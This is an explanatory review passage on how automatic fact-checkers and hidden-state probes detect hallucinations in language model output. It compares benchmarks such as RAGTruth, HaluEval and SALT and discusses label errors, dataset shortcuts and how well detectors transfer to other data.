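SAFE and VeriScore handle each claim separately, so they often search for the same facts several times. VeriFastScore (2025) instead collects evidence sentence by sentence and gives all of it to one small model. The model then extracts and judges all the claims in roughly one pass, as *ElementCheck* (2026) explains.

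Zheng and colleagues went further and trained a model, also called EAVer, to plan the whole check:

1. It lists the claims and groups those about the same person or thing.
2. It rates its confidence in each claim. If its confidence is high for a whole group, it judges the group without searching.
3. Otherwise it searches and summarizes the results in a short note.
4. It uses the note to judge every claim in the group.

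The method was tested on FaStFact-Bench, a set of answers with human labels for 6,954 claims. In the table, macro-F1 is the average of the F1 for supported claims and the F1 for unsupported ones. The number of searches is averaged over this set and another one.

| Checker | Searches per answer | Macro-F1 | Unsupported claims accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, no search | 0 | 54.3 | 90% |
| GPT-4.1, no search | 0 | 70.7 | 61% |
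| Claude Opus 4.8, no search | 0 | 72.2 | 42% |
| FActScore | 36 | 64.6 | 47% |
| SAFE | 107 | 62.1 | 66% |
| VeriScore | 19 | 60.9 | 50% |
| VeriFastScore | 16 | 65.0 | 36% |
| EAVer, based on Qwen3-8B | 3 | 74.1 | 36% |

EAVer has the best macro-F1 and needs few searches, but it still accepts more than a third of the unsupported claims. The older pipelines did worse than GPT-4.1 without search, although FActScore, SAFE and VeriScore also used GPT-4.1 in this test. The comparison is not entirely fair because each checker was scored on a somewhat different set of claims. The test scored a verdict only if the claim's wording was close to that of a human-extracted claim, and the pipelines split text quite differently from the human annotators.

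Skipping the search can also lead to wrong verdicts. On the other test set, EAVer's verdicts were right for 85% of the claims in which it had high confidence. A model is likely to have high confidence in a popular myth, so the myth can pass without a search that would have exposed it. Accuracy was lowest, at 67%, for claims with medium confidence. Zheng and colleagues give the year of Einstein's Nobel Prize as an example. Einstein received the 1921 prize in 1922, so a search returns pages with both years.

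### How often the verdicts are right

In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) audited VeriScore on text from variants of Llama-3.1-8B. Two of the researchers labeled 300 claims, half of which VeriScore had marked "supported", without seeing its verdicts. VeriScore agreed with their final labels on 84% of the claims. The two researchers agreed with each other on only 78%, so part of the problem is that many claims are hard to judge.

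Where both researchers agreed, VeriScore was correct on 97% of the claims it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected, so it wrongly counted about a third of the rejected claims as errors.

This matters for most results on long answers, including those of Han and colleagues and Obeso and colleagues, because similar pipelines supplied the labels. If other checkers make mistakes at VeriScore's rates, and the mistakes are unrelated to a detector's scores, the formula for label errors given earlier puts the measured AUROC of a perfect detector at:

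0.5 + 0.5 × (0.65 + 0.97 − 1) = 0.81

The same errors would shrink a true difference of 0.10 between two detectors to about 0.06. An AUROC of 0.75 on long text may therefore understate how well a detector works, and a difference of 0.01 or 0.02 is weak evidence that one detector is better than another. The 0.81 figure is a rough guide because the error rates come from a small audit of one checker.

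The results also depend on the source. When Amatya and colleagues checked the same biographies against each person's Wikipedia article instead of the web, the share of supported claims fell by about 20 percentage points. The article supported only two fifths of the claims that web search had supported. Claim extraction is also unstable, and two runs on the same answers produced identical lists of claims less than half the time.

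Many checkers give a true claim without evidence the same label as a false one. *Frontier models need only one text* (2026) labels them separately. It used Gemini 4 Argon with Google Search to check 5,477 claims that AI models had made in explanations about the authorship of peer reviews. The checker found 5,192 claims supported, 161 contradicted and 61 without enough evidence, and couldn't assess the other 63. With only two labels, 222 claims would have counted as "unsupported", 61 of them (27%) only for lack of evidence. The share is probably higher for claims about obscure people, because the web has less information about them.

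### What a check costs

At Han and colleagues' estimate of about $6.60 per 1,000 claims, checking an answer with 25 claims costs about 17 cents. *ClaimCheck* (2025) gives higher estimates, at about $30 per 1,000 claims for GPT-4o with web search and $10 for a system built from small models. Searches make up about two thirds of the cost in both Han and colleagues' study and *VEX-Bench* (2026). In *VEX-Bench*, the cheapest models wrote an article for about 0.1 cents, while checking it cost more than 20 cents.

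Some methods save money when the evidence is already at hand. The pipeline in *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* (2026) starts with a small entailment model and accepts a claim if the model gives a probability above 99% that a passage supports it. Only the remaining claims go to a large language model. In *DEER* (2025), GPT-5-mini compares claims with a few selected passages for $0.95 per 1,000 claims. Its accuracy was 77% on the original claims and 88.5% on deliberately altered ones.

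Human checking costs far more than automatic checking. Min and colleagues' cost of $4 per biography is roughly $100 to $150 per 1,000 claims. Human annotation for the two datasets in *VeriTrail* (2025) cost about $1,650 and $2,400 per 1,000 claims. These prices explain why most studies accept automatic labels despite their errors.

### Answers that should follow a document

Many systems retrieve documents first and have the model answer from them, which is called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). The checker can use those documents as evidence, so it doesn't need to search. It only has to determine whether they support every claim in the answer.

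The main dataset for this task is *RAGTruth* (2024), which contains nearly 18,000 responses from six 2023 models. The models answered questions, summarized news or turned structured data into prose. Human annotators marked each faulty passage as either a conflict with the source or baseless information, which the source neither states nor implies. Studies that use these human labels avoid the labeling errors of automatic checkers.

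In RAGTruth's test set, 9% of GPT-4's responses contain errors, compared with 56% of Mistral-7B's, and the rate ranges from 18% to 64% between tasks. A detector can therefore raise its AUROC just by recognizing the task or the model's style. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues, 2025) attributes much of the leading detectors' performance on RAGTruth to a spurious correlation.

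### Observer probes

Like Han and colleagues' claim probe, an observer probe uses a second model to read a finished text, but this model also reads the source document. In *A Single Direction of Truth*, O'Neill, Chalnev and colleagues (2025) give a Gemma-2 model a source text followed by a continuation. A linear probe then reads one hidden state at the period that ends the last sentence and predicts whether the source supports that sentence. This is a single-token method, so to check a long answer, the probe would have to read a separate hidden state for each sentence.

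On two sets of news summaries, the probe reached F1 scores of 0.97 and 0.99. That was 5 to 8 points better than Lookback Lens, a detector based on the lookback ratio. But GPT-4.1 models wrote the test sentences, using one prompt for correct sentences and another that asked for a made-up detail. The probe may have learned to tell which prompt produced a sentence, and O'Neill and colleagues acknowledge that this could inflate the scores.

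The harder test, ContraTales, consists of short stories whose last sentence may contradict an earlier one, as when a character described as bald goes for a haircut. The largest observer, with 27 billion parameters, reached an F1 of 0.84 at its best layer. In the comparison with other methods, the probe scored 0.75, ahead of word overlap at 0.66 and Lookback Lens at 0.48. If half of the stories contain a contradiction, flagging every story would give an F1 of 0.67, so 0.75 is a modest result.

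The probe seems to respond partly to whether a sentence repeats earlier material. In another experiment, O'Neill and colleagues added the probe's direction to the hidden states of Gemma-2-2B when it began to write a summary. Pushing one way raised the hallucination rate to 86% and nearly eliminated repetition. Pushing the other way gave a hallucination rate of 35% but a repetition rate of 84%. The probe also gave its lowest scores to repetitive passages in a large collection of ordinary text. Repetition is a useful clue in a news summary, but relying on it could make the probe more likely to flag a correct conclusion that the source never states.

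Rathmayr and colleagues use many positions instead of one. Their Grounding Probe works as follows:

1. The observer reads the documents, the question and the response in one pass.
2. The software averages the hidden states of all response tokens at a middle layer.
3. It rescales this average and reduces it to the 512 combinations of numbers that vary most in the training data.
4. A linear probe turns these into the probability that the response contains unsupported material.

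The third step keeps the probe from memorizing its 15,090 training responses. Removing it lowered the test AUROC by 0.03 to 0.10, but a stronger penalty on large weights worked just as well as the step.

These are the results on RAGTruth's 2,700 test responses. LettuceDetect is a text classifier trained to mark unsupported passages, and MiniCheck is an entailment model.

| Detector | AUROC | F1 at a threshold of 0.5 |
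|---|---|---|
| MiniCheck | 0.663 | 0.577 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, asked for a verdict | 0.661 | 0.239 |
| LettuceDetect, large version | 0.864 | 0.792 |
| Grounding Probe, Qwen2.5-3B | 0.879 | 0.738 |
| Grounding Probe, Qwen2.5-14B | 0.894 | 0.763 |
| LettuceDetect and the 14B probe, averaged | 0.924 | 0.820 |

The most relevant comparison for single-token scores is with a direct question. The researchers asked the same observer whether any part of the response was unsupported and used the probability of "Yes" as the score. For each of four observers, the probe's AUROC was at least 0.166 higher than the direct question's. This gap probably overstates the difference, because the probe was trained on thousands of labeled examples while the question was asked without any. The researchers also tried only one wording, which gave a below-chance AUROC of 0.418 with Llama-3.1-8B.

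They also compared a probe on the average of all response tokens with one on the second-to-last token. In tests on part of the training data, averaging raised AUROC by 0.100 to 0.123, even when each method used its own best layer. Most whole-response probes showed a much smaller gain on short answers. The large gain is surprising because an average can easily dilute a small error. Averaging may help because it captures the type of task and the writer's style, both of which predict the error rate in RAGTruth. When the researchers scored the responses from each of the six models separately, the 14B probe's AUROC averaged 0.857 instead of 0.894.

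The probe's default threshold also works poorly for more accurate models. On responses from GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, about 10% of which contained errors, its F1 was about 0.40. On summaries from another dataset, its AUROC was between 0.64 and 0.70, so a new kind of text probably requires new labels. Within those limits, the probe is a fast first filter: on one Nvidia A100, the observers took 60 to 198 milliseconds per response.

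### Reading the answer with and without the document

A Grounding Probe gives the whole response one score. Furumai, Haruta and colleagues (2026), in *CORTEX*, score every token by measuring how much the document changes the way a second model reads it. The model reads the answer twice, once with the document and once without. For token i, the difference between the two hidden states is:

Δhᵢ = hᵢ(with document) − hᵢ(without document)

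If the document says that Curie taught in Paris, it should change how the model processes "Paris" in the answer. An invented detail should show a weaker or less coherent change. But a later sentence may build on a fact that the answer has already taken from the document, in which case the document adds little at that point. CORTEX therefore also calculates how far the change at a token exceeds the changes at the earlier tokens to which it attends:

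cᵢ = Δhᵢ − Σⱼ αᵢⱼ Δhⱼ, summing over earlier answer tokens j

Here αᵢⱼ is the attention weight from token i to token j. A small neural network turns Δhᵢ and cᵢ into a score. A final step smooths the scores, assuming that neighboring tokens nearly always have the same label.

Furumai and colleagues tested CORTEX on the question-answering part of RAGTruth. The table shows token-level results with Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Mistral-7B as readers. RAGLens splits hidden states into separate features and selects those that predict errors.

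| Detector | Area under the precision-recall curve | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Surprisal | 0.05 / 0.05 / 0.05 | 0.47 / 0.47 / 0.47 |
| SAPLMA, applied to each token | 0.39 / 0.42 / 0.40 | 0.89 / 0.88 / 0.88 |
| RAGLens | 0.43 / 0.46 / 0.42 | 0.90 / 0.91 / 0.89 |
| CORTEX | 0.57 / 0.59 / 0.55 | 0.93 / 0.94 / 0.92 |

The first column is more informative because unsupported tokens are rare. CORTEX has a clear lead, but only part of it comes from comparing the two readings. With Qwen, Δh alone reached 0.47, barely above RAGLens. Adding c raised this to 0.53, and smoothing raised it to 0.59. Smoothing would work with any token scores, but the other detectors in the table did not use it.

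CORTEX scores a whole answer by its highest token score, while SAPLMA reads the last token. On RAGTruth, CORTEX's AUROC was higher than SAPLMA's by 0.01, 0.05 and 0.08 with the three readers. On HalluRAG, where answers are about a quarter as long, their AUROCs were within 0.01. Reading every token may help more on longer text, but the datasets also differ in other ways, and GPT-4o supplied the labels for HalluRAG.

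### Errors that outside text does not reveal

A check against a document can't find an error in the document itself. If a hospital's guideline lists the wrong dose, an answer that repeats it will pass. Public sources also contain errors. Min and colleagues found a Wikipedia article that credited a film with various awards for a first-time director, although the article's own table listed only one.

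A document check can also reject true statements that the document doesn't contain. A company wants this if its support system may use only approved documents, but Furumai and colleagues note that it can be a drawback in a general assistant.

Some claims have no findable evidence. One biography stated that the actor Kang Ji-hwan had donated to various charities, which the Wikipedia article on Kang didn't mention. The annotators marked the claim as unsupported, but its absence from the article is poor evidence that it is false. Of 30 unsupported claims by Perplexity AI that Min and colleagues examined, seven required reading a whole page to notice that something was missing or inconsistent. Claims about private events and unpublished results pose the same problem for a web search, and sending more queries doesn't solve it.

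Checking the claims in an answer also can't reveal omissions. In another of Min and colleagues' examples, a short biography of Mary I of England gets nearly every fact right. It describes her exclusion from the succession but not how she returned to it and became queen.

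## How detectors fare when the test data are controlled

A detector can reach a high AUROC without detecting errors if something else in the test data separates the false answers from the correct ones. Suppose people write the correct answers in a dataset and a language model writes the false ones. For the question "Where was Marie Curie born?", the correct answer might be "Warsaw" and the false one "Marie Curie was born in the city of Kraków." A probe can then score well by telling single words from full sentences. Keeping the test questions out of the training data doesn't prevent this, because correct and false answers differ in the same way in both parts of the dataset. The problem only shows up when somebody tests the detector on answers from another source.

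### Answers whose wording gives the label away

*PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) tests 22 detection methods on six datasets, running all 22 on Llama-3.3-70B and a few on 11 other open models. In four datasets (HaluEval, MedHallu, TruthfulQA and a set of legal questions), the model reads answers that come with the dataset instead of writing its own.

To find out how much the wording alone reveals, they added a control that never runs the language model. It turns each answer into a list of word counts, with more weight on rare words (a scheme known as TF-IDF), and compares two answers:

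score = cos(tfidf(false answer), tfidf(reference answer))

This control had an AUROC of 0.98 on HaluEval, 0.89 on the legal questions, 0.71 on MedHallu and 0.69 on TruthfulQA. Hussain and Kantarcioglu therefore discount any method whose AUROC is within 0.05 of the control's. Their own probe, DRIFT, scored 0.96 on the answers supplied with HaluEval but only 0.62 when the model wrote its own answers to the same questions.

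The control is weaker evidence than its 0.98 result suggests, because it uses the reference answer, which a detector in real use doesn't have. Nearly every false answer uses different words from the reference. A better control would score each answer on its own, such as a word-count classifier trained on other questions. The printed formula also gives each pair of answers a single score, so it can't rank one answer above the other.

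The drop to 0.62 doesn't depend on the control, but it may have other causes. A model's own mistakes are probably harder to detect than ones that ChatGPT made up on request. The paper's figures are also inconsistent, since DRIFT scores 0.96 on HaluEval and 0.55 on MedHallu in one table, but 0.91 and 0.89 in another.

*Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (Aiersilan, 2026) provides better evidence about HaluEval by comparing detectors on three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. One score measures how evenly the last token of an answer spreads its attention over the earlier tokens. In the models' first layer, its AUROC was 0.87 to 0.94 on HaluEval questions that come with a source passage. Aiersilan attributes this to attention concentrating on the relevant words when the passage supports the answer.

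The first layer's attention score probably depends little on whether the passage supports the answer, because that layer computes its attention before any token has drawn on the others. The score can depend on which words are present, where they appear and how long the text is. A simple cue, such as the answer's length or final punctuation mark, is a more natural explanation for the HaluEval result. HaluEval's labels therefore seem to be readable from surface features, as Hussain and Kantarcioglu suspected. On the other three datasets in the comparison, which have no source passage, attention scored between 0.49 and 0.77 even at the best of three layers.

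### The last token against the whole response

DRIFT reads the whole response, so its results can be compared with those of a last-token probe. It works as follows:

1. The software takes the hidden states at four layers, 60% to 85% of the way through the model.
2. It averages each layer over all response tokens.
3. For each of the six pairs of layers, it subtracts one average from the other and adds their cosine and their distance.
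4. A logistic regression turns the resulting 49,164 numbers (for Llama-3.3-70B) into a probability.

The table shows AUROCs on TruthfulQA and on HaluBench, a set of questions from several fields. SAPLMA here is a linear version of Azaria and Mitchell's last-token classifier.

| Method | What it reads | HaluBench, Llama-3.3-70B | HaluBench, average of 12 models | TruthfulQA, average of 12 models |
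|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAPLMA | Last token, one layer | 0.911 | 0.879 | 0.706 |
| DRIFT | All tokens, differences between layers | 0.915 | 0.879 | 0.669 |
| DRIFT without the differences | All tokens, layers joined end to end | 0.911 | 0.883 | 0.718 |
| SelfCheckGPT | Ten further answers | 0.535 | 0.557 | 0.539 |

The three probes tied on HaluBench, so reading every token worked no better than reading only the last one. Using the differences between layers didn't help either. This is expected, because a weighted sum of those differences is also a weighted sum of the layers themselves, so they give a linear probe almost no new information.

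Hussain and Kantarcioglu's own results cast doubt on their view that HaluBench is a fair test because models wrote its text freely. The text control scores 0.77 on HaluBench in the main table, although a diagram shows about 0.50. The highest HaluBench score, 0.97, comes from a method they describe as working only with supplied answers. The probes score 0.91, still about 0.14 above the control, but part of that score may come from wording.

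SelfCheckGPT's 0.54 is surprisingly low for a method that did well on GPT-3's biographies. The temperature setting may explain it. According to the paper's appendix, all generation used a temperature of zero, at which a model always picks the most probable token. If that included SelfCheckGPT's ten samples, they would have been nearly identical, and their agreement would carry no information. But the main text describes the samples as random, so it's unclear which setting applied.

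Sampling also performed at chance in Aiersilan's comparison, but the test design made this unavoidable, whatever the quality of the method. On four datasets of 400 items each, the best probes reached AUROCs of 0.90 to 1.00, and no sampling score exceeded 0.541. Each question appeared in one item with a true answer and in another with a false answer. The sampling scores measured only how much five or ten new answers to the question differed from each other, so both items got essentially the same score and the AUROC had to be close to 0.5.

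Aiersilan acknowledges this mismatch and doesn't present the result as a limit of sampling in general. Comparing the supplied answer with the samples, as SelfCheckGPT does, would fix the mismatch. The study provides no evidence about how well the sampling checks for long answers work.

The probes' task was easier than their scores suggest. They scored 1.00 on a set that contains 200 true statements but draws on only 78 facts, such as capitals and chemical symbols. Many of those statements must repeat the same fact, so a probe could have been trained on facts that also appeared in the test data. The train-test split balanced the labels but didn't keep the two answers to a question together.

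### Task type as a shortcut on RAGTruth

RAGTruth avoids some of these problems, because its responses are real model output and people labeled the errors. But it has a different shortcut, since a detector can use the type of task to predict errors. Dubanowska and colleagues found errors in 86% of the Llama-2-7B responses that turned structured data into prose, compared with 52% for question answering and 46% for summaries.

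A deliberately naive classifier that flags every data-to-text response and nothing else had an AUROC of 0.71 over the whole dataset. SAPLMA had 0.70, and a probe trained to predict semantic entropy had 0.71. ReDeEP, then the leading method, had 0.73 to 0.75. It estimates how much a response relies on the supplied documents and how much on what the model learned in training.

When Dubanowska and colleagues scored each task separately, ReDeEP fell to 0.64 on question answering, 0.58 on summaries and 0.40 on data-to-text. A hidden-state probe can easily use the same shortcut. The data-to-text prompts are written in JSON, a format for structured data, and a linear probe on the last token identified them with an AUROC of 1.0.

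The naive classifier's equal AUROC doesn't prove that the other detectors used the shortcut, since two methods can reach the same score for different reasons. The results for separate tasks are stronger evidence. Reporting each task separately, as RAGTruth does, also fixes the problem without discarding the dataset.

### Two opposite results on RAGTruth

Hussain and Kantarcioglu call RAGTruth an unsolved benchmark for detectors that read hidden states, and they write that all their methods scored between 0.43 and 0.57 on it. But their own table lists 0.78 for one method and 0.39 for another, and a longer table in the appendix repeats both figures.

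The method that scores 0.78 samples ten completions, calculates how much each number in the hidden state varies between them, and trains a logistic regression on these variances. The row for the best result in each column gives 0.57, so both that row and the text omit the higher figure. Either 0.78 is a mistake and the table is unreliable, or the claim that nothing works on RAGTruth is wrong and the best detector in the study combines sampling with a trained probe.

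The Grounding Probes of Rathmayr and colleagues reached 0.88 to 0.89 on the same dataset. The table compares the two setups.

| | Hussain and Kantarcioglu | Rathmayr and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Training responses | about 400 | 15,090 |
| Test responses | about 100 | 2,700 |
| Tokens read | Average of all (DRIFT) or last (SAPLMA) | Average of all |
| Numbers given to the classifier | 49,164 (DRIFT) | 512 |
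| Label | One per response | One per response |

The label unit can't explain the gap, because it's the same in both studies. Averaging can't explain it either, since DRIFT also averages over tokens and scored 0.47.

The amount of training data probably explains part of this, since DRIFT had far more inputs than training examples. Even with 15,090 examples, Rathmayr and colleagues' largest probe had an AUROC of 0.9995 on its training data before they limited its inputs, but only 0.80 on the test data. With 5,000 labeled responses, their probes reached 0.73 to 0.80.

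But a shortage of labeled data may not be enough to reduce a probe to chance. On TruthfulQA, DRIFT came close to its best result with just 250 labeled examples. The small test set adds noise, but not enough to make a good probe look useless. With 31 errors among 100 responses, a useless detector would have an AUROC between about 0.38 and 0.62 in 95% of tests, so scores of 0.43 to 0.57 are consistent with chance. A probe with a true AUROC of 0.85 would almost never score as low as 0.47.

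Another possibility is that the labels didn't match the text. RAGTruth's annotators labeled responses from six 2023 models, none of which is among the 12 in PARALLAX. Hussain and Kantarcioglu describe the dataset as one where "the model produces the response freely", but their description leaves open whether Llama-3.3-70B wrote new responses or read the existing ones. If it wrote new ones, the old labels belong to different text, and every method should score close to 0.5. If it read the existing ones, the labels are valid, but the test doesn't show how the model represents its own errors.

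The choice of responses may also affect the results. Hussain and Kantarcioglu describe their sample as news and questions, which suggests that it contains no data-to-text responses. If so, detectors could not have used the shortcut that Dubanowska and colleagues found.

That shortcut helps the Grounding Probes, but it doesn't account for most of their success. The largest probe's AUROC falls from 0.894 on the whole test set to 0.859 when we average its results on the three tasks. On question answering alone, the four probes scored 0.86 to 0.87. Response length also predicts errors, with an AUROC of 0.66. However, comparing only responses of similar length lowered the largest probe's score only to 0.881.

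The Grounding Probes' result therefore deserves more weight. It rests on 27 times as many test responses, and Rathmayr and colleagues measured how much the obvious shortcuts contributed. They acknowledge that the training and test data follow the same annotation rules, so the probe may have learned some of the annotators' habits. PARALLAX is better evidence that a small labeled sample may not be enough than that hidden states lack the information.

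### Simple probes and one direction per dataset

If a dataset has an easy shortcut, a complicated detector has no advantage over a simple one. In *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, Lee, Seo and Lim (2026) asked how complex a detector must be to pick up the hallucination signal itself. They used three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and three datasets (TruthfulQA and two sets of dialogues). All answers came with the datasets, and every probe read the hidden state of the last token.

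The vector δ is the average hidden state of the false answers minus that of the correct ones, which is Marks and Tegmark's truth vector with the sign reversed. The AUROCs in the table are averages over the nine combinations of model and dataset.

| Classifier | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Position along δ only | 0.834 |
| Linear probe, no penalty on large weights | 0.928 |
| Linear probe, strong penalty on large weights | 0.952 |
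| Linear probe after removing δ | 0.499 |

None of 12 more complex designs beat the linear probe with the strong penalty, and a small neural network scored within 0.002 of it. The best probe scored 0.118 higher than δ, which is another measure of how much a detector loses by relying on one vector. Most of this gap arises because δ ignores how the numbers in the hidden state vary together, and a classifier that corrects for this reached 0.920.

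Strengthening the penalty raised the linear probe's score from 0.935 to 0.957 on the instruction-tuned models. Many of the gains reported for detectors that read the whole response are about as large as this gain of 0.022, so some of those detectors may have beaten only a badly tuned baseline.

The comparison may be unfair to complex detectors. Lee and colleagues designed the 12 alternatives themselves, each to test one idea, and these weren't the best published systems. The study also ran published detectors such as HaloScope, which scored 0.61, but tested them on supplied answers instead of the model-written text they were designed for.

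The collapse to 0.499 sounds like proof that the signal lies in a single direction, but it follows from the mathematics. Once we subtract each hidden state's component along δ, the two groups have exactly the same average in the training data:

μ′(false) − μ′(correct) = δ − δ = 0

When two groups have the same average, the best logistic regression gives every input a weight of zero, and its AUROC is 0.5. This is true for any kind of data, so the other rows of the table are more informative. They show that δ alone is not enough.

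More importantly, the direction δ differs between datasets. The directions from two datasets had a cosine of about 0.12 (an angle of about 83 degrees), so a vector learned on one dataset is nearly useless on another. Lee and colleagues think different kinds of hallucination have different directions, but quirks in how each dataset's creators wrote the false answers would produce the same result.

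Two of their checks suggest that δ reflects more than quirks. Answer length alone had an AUROC of only 0.51 to 0.61. Pushing Qwen2.5-7B's hidden states along δ also made the model less truthful on TruthfulQA, while removing that component made it more truthful. Neither check rules out the possibility that δ reflects subtler features of wording.

A small pilot tested detection on a model's own answers, the step that matters most for real use. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct answered 817 TruthfulQA questions, 370 of them falsely. A probe on supplied answers had scored 0.943, but the direction δ from those answers scored 0.477 on the model's own answers, so the direction doesn't carry over. A probe trained on the model's own answers might still work. Obeso and colleagues trained their probes that way, and the probes worked well on long text.

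### Detectors outside their training data

Dubanowska and colleagues tested whole detectors this way. They trained or tuned five of them on RAGTruth and applied them to SQuAD, a set of questions about supplied passages. The AUROCs were between 0.48 and 0.55. Transfer between RAGTruth tasks didn't work much better, with most AUROCs below 0.6.

Some of these figures may be too pessimistic. AUROC should come from a detector's scores, but several entries look as if they come from its yes-or-no verdicts. In that case the formula reduces to:

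(share of errors flagged + share of correct items not flagged) / 2

One detector flagged every response in a new task and got exactly 0.5000, which this formula gives any detector that flags everything. This can happen when the scores of all responses rise together on a new dataset, even if the detector still ranks false responses above correct ones. In that case, a new threshold would fix the problem. SAPLMA also flagged everything on SQuAD, but a poor threshold can't explain its AUROC of 0.55, because AUROC is calculated from the scores without a threshold.

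Other results on transfer are mixed. Rathmayr and colleagues' probes, trained only on RAGTruth, scored 0.84 to 0.94 on HaluEval's questions and 0.68 to 0.80 on its dialogues. These probes can't have learned HaluEval's quirks in training, but a general cue such as length might work on both datasets. DRIFT scored 0.73 on HaluBench after training on HaluEval, but 0.31 after training on RAGTruth, which means it ranked most pairs of answers in the wrong order.

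Apart from RAGTruth, which has paragraphs, the datasets in these studies contain only single answers to questions, short statements or turns in a dialogue. Even on RAGTruth, all the detectors above gave each response a single score. The tie between the last token and the whole response on HaluBench is therefore weak evidence about longer text, such as a biography with 25 claims.

### Long outputs with exact answers

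Tests on long text usually rely on an AI judge for their labels, and the judge adds errors. Amit, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026) removed the judge in *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* by using tasks with exactly one right output, which a program can calculate. Their benchmark, SALT, splits each output into items, such as the entries of a matrix, and compares each item with the right answer at the same position.

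| Task | What the model writes | Average number of items |
|---|---|---|
| DNA translation | The partner of each letter in a DNA sequence | 97 |
| Kronecker product | A matrix with every product of an entry from one matrix and an entry from another | 29 |
| Logic | All truth values that follow from given formulas | 21 |
| Word collection | All words of one kind in a passage, in order | 20 |
| Code | The output of a Python function | 13 |
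| Matrix multiplication | The product of two small matrices | 3 |

Amit and colleagues compared scores based on token probabilities with P(True) and stated confidence in more than 50 models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro. They did not test sampling checks or trained probes.

Token probabilities ranked items better than both ways of asking the model, and they were also better calibrated. The sum of the log probabilities of an item's tokens ranked items best. But when Amit and colleagues compared items only with others in the same output, AUROCs for most models were between 0.45 and 0.7. Someone looking for the one false date in a biography needs this comparison, but few studies report it.

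A perfect detector would score an AUROC of 1.0 on SALT, whereas VeriScore's labeling errors would limit it to about 0.81. Bad labels from a judge therefore can't explain the weak results on SALT, and a detector can't raise its AUROC by sharing the judge's mistakes.

The labels are exact but strict, because an item counts as wrong if it is out of position. Suppose a model has to list 20 colors and leaves out the third. The 17 later colors each move up one place and count as wrong, unless a color happens to repeat, although the model made only one mistake. A score that stays high for those 17 colors is arguably right, but the test counts it as a failure. Amit and colleagues also tried a method that allows for such shifts, which changed the results on some tasks. They consider strict positions more realistic.

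Whole lines were easier to rank than single items when the researchers pooled all the outputs. Bouchard and colleagues found the opposite for biographies, where sentences were harder to judge than claims. With pooled outputs, a detector can raise its score by telling easy problems from hard ones, which may be simpler with lines. A sentence in a biography also mixes several unrelated facts, while the entries in a matrix row come from the same kind of calculation.

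None of the six tasks requires knowledge of the world, so they provide only limited evidence about factual errors. Token probabilities might well behave differently when a model miscalculates a matrix entry than when it invents an award to fill a gap in its knowledge.

SALT provides unusually direct evidence that errors in a long output lead to more errors. When 15% of the earlier items were wrong, the next item was right only about half the time. This could just mean that hard problems produce many errors, so Amit and colleagues edited the models' DNA answers and had the models continue from there. In this task, changing one letter doesn't affect the right answer for the next. Making correct letters wrong lowered the chance that the next letter was right by 0.23 on average, while correcting wrong letters raised it by 0.12. Fan and colleagues assumed a similar effect when they let doubt about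 one claim lower the scores of later ones.

Reasoning made the models more accurate but their confidence less informative. Amit and colleagues compared ordinary models with reasoning versions of the same size, and also asked the ordinary models to reason step by step. Accuracy rose by 78% in relative terms, while AUROC fell by 23%. This is probably because a reasoning model reaches its result before it writes the final answer. It then copies the result with near certainty, whether or not it's right, and any uncertainty appears earlier, in the reasoning text that these scores leave out.
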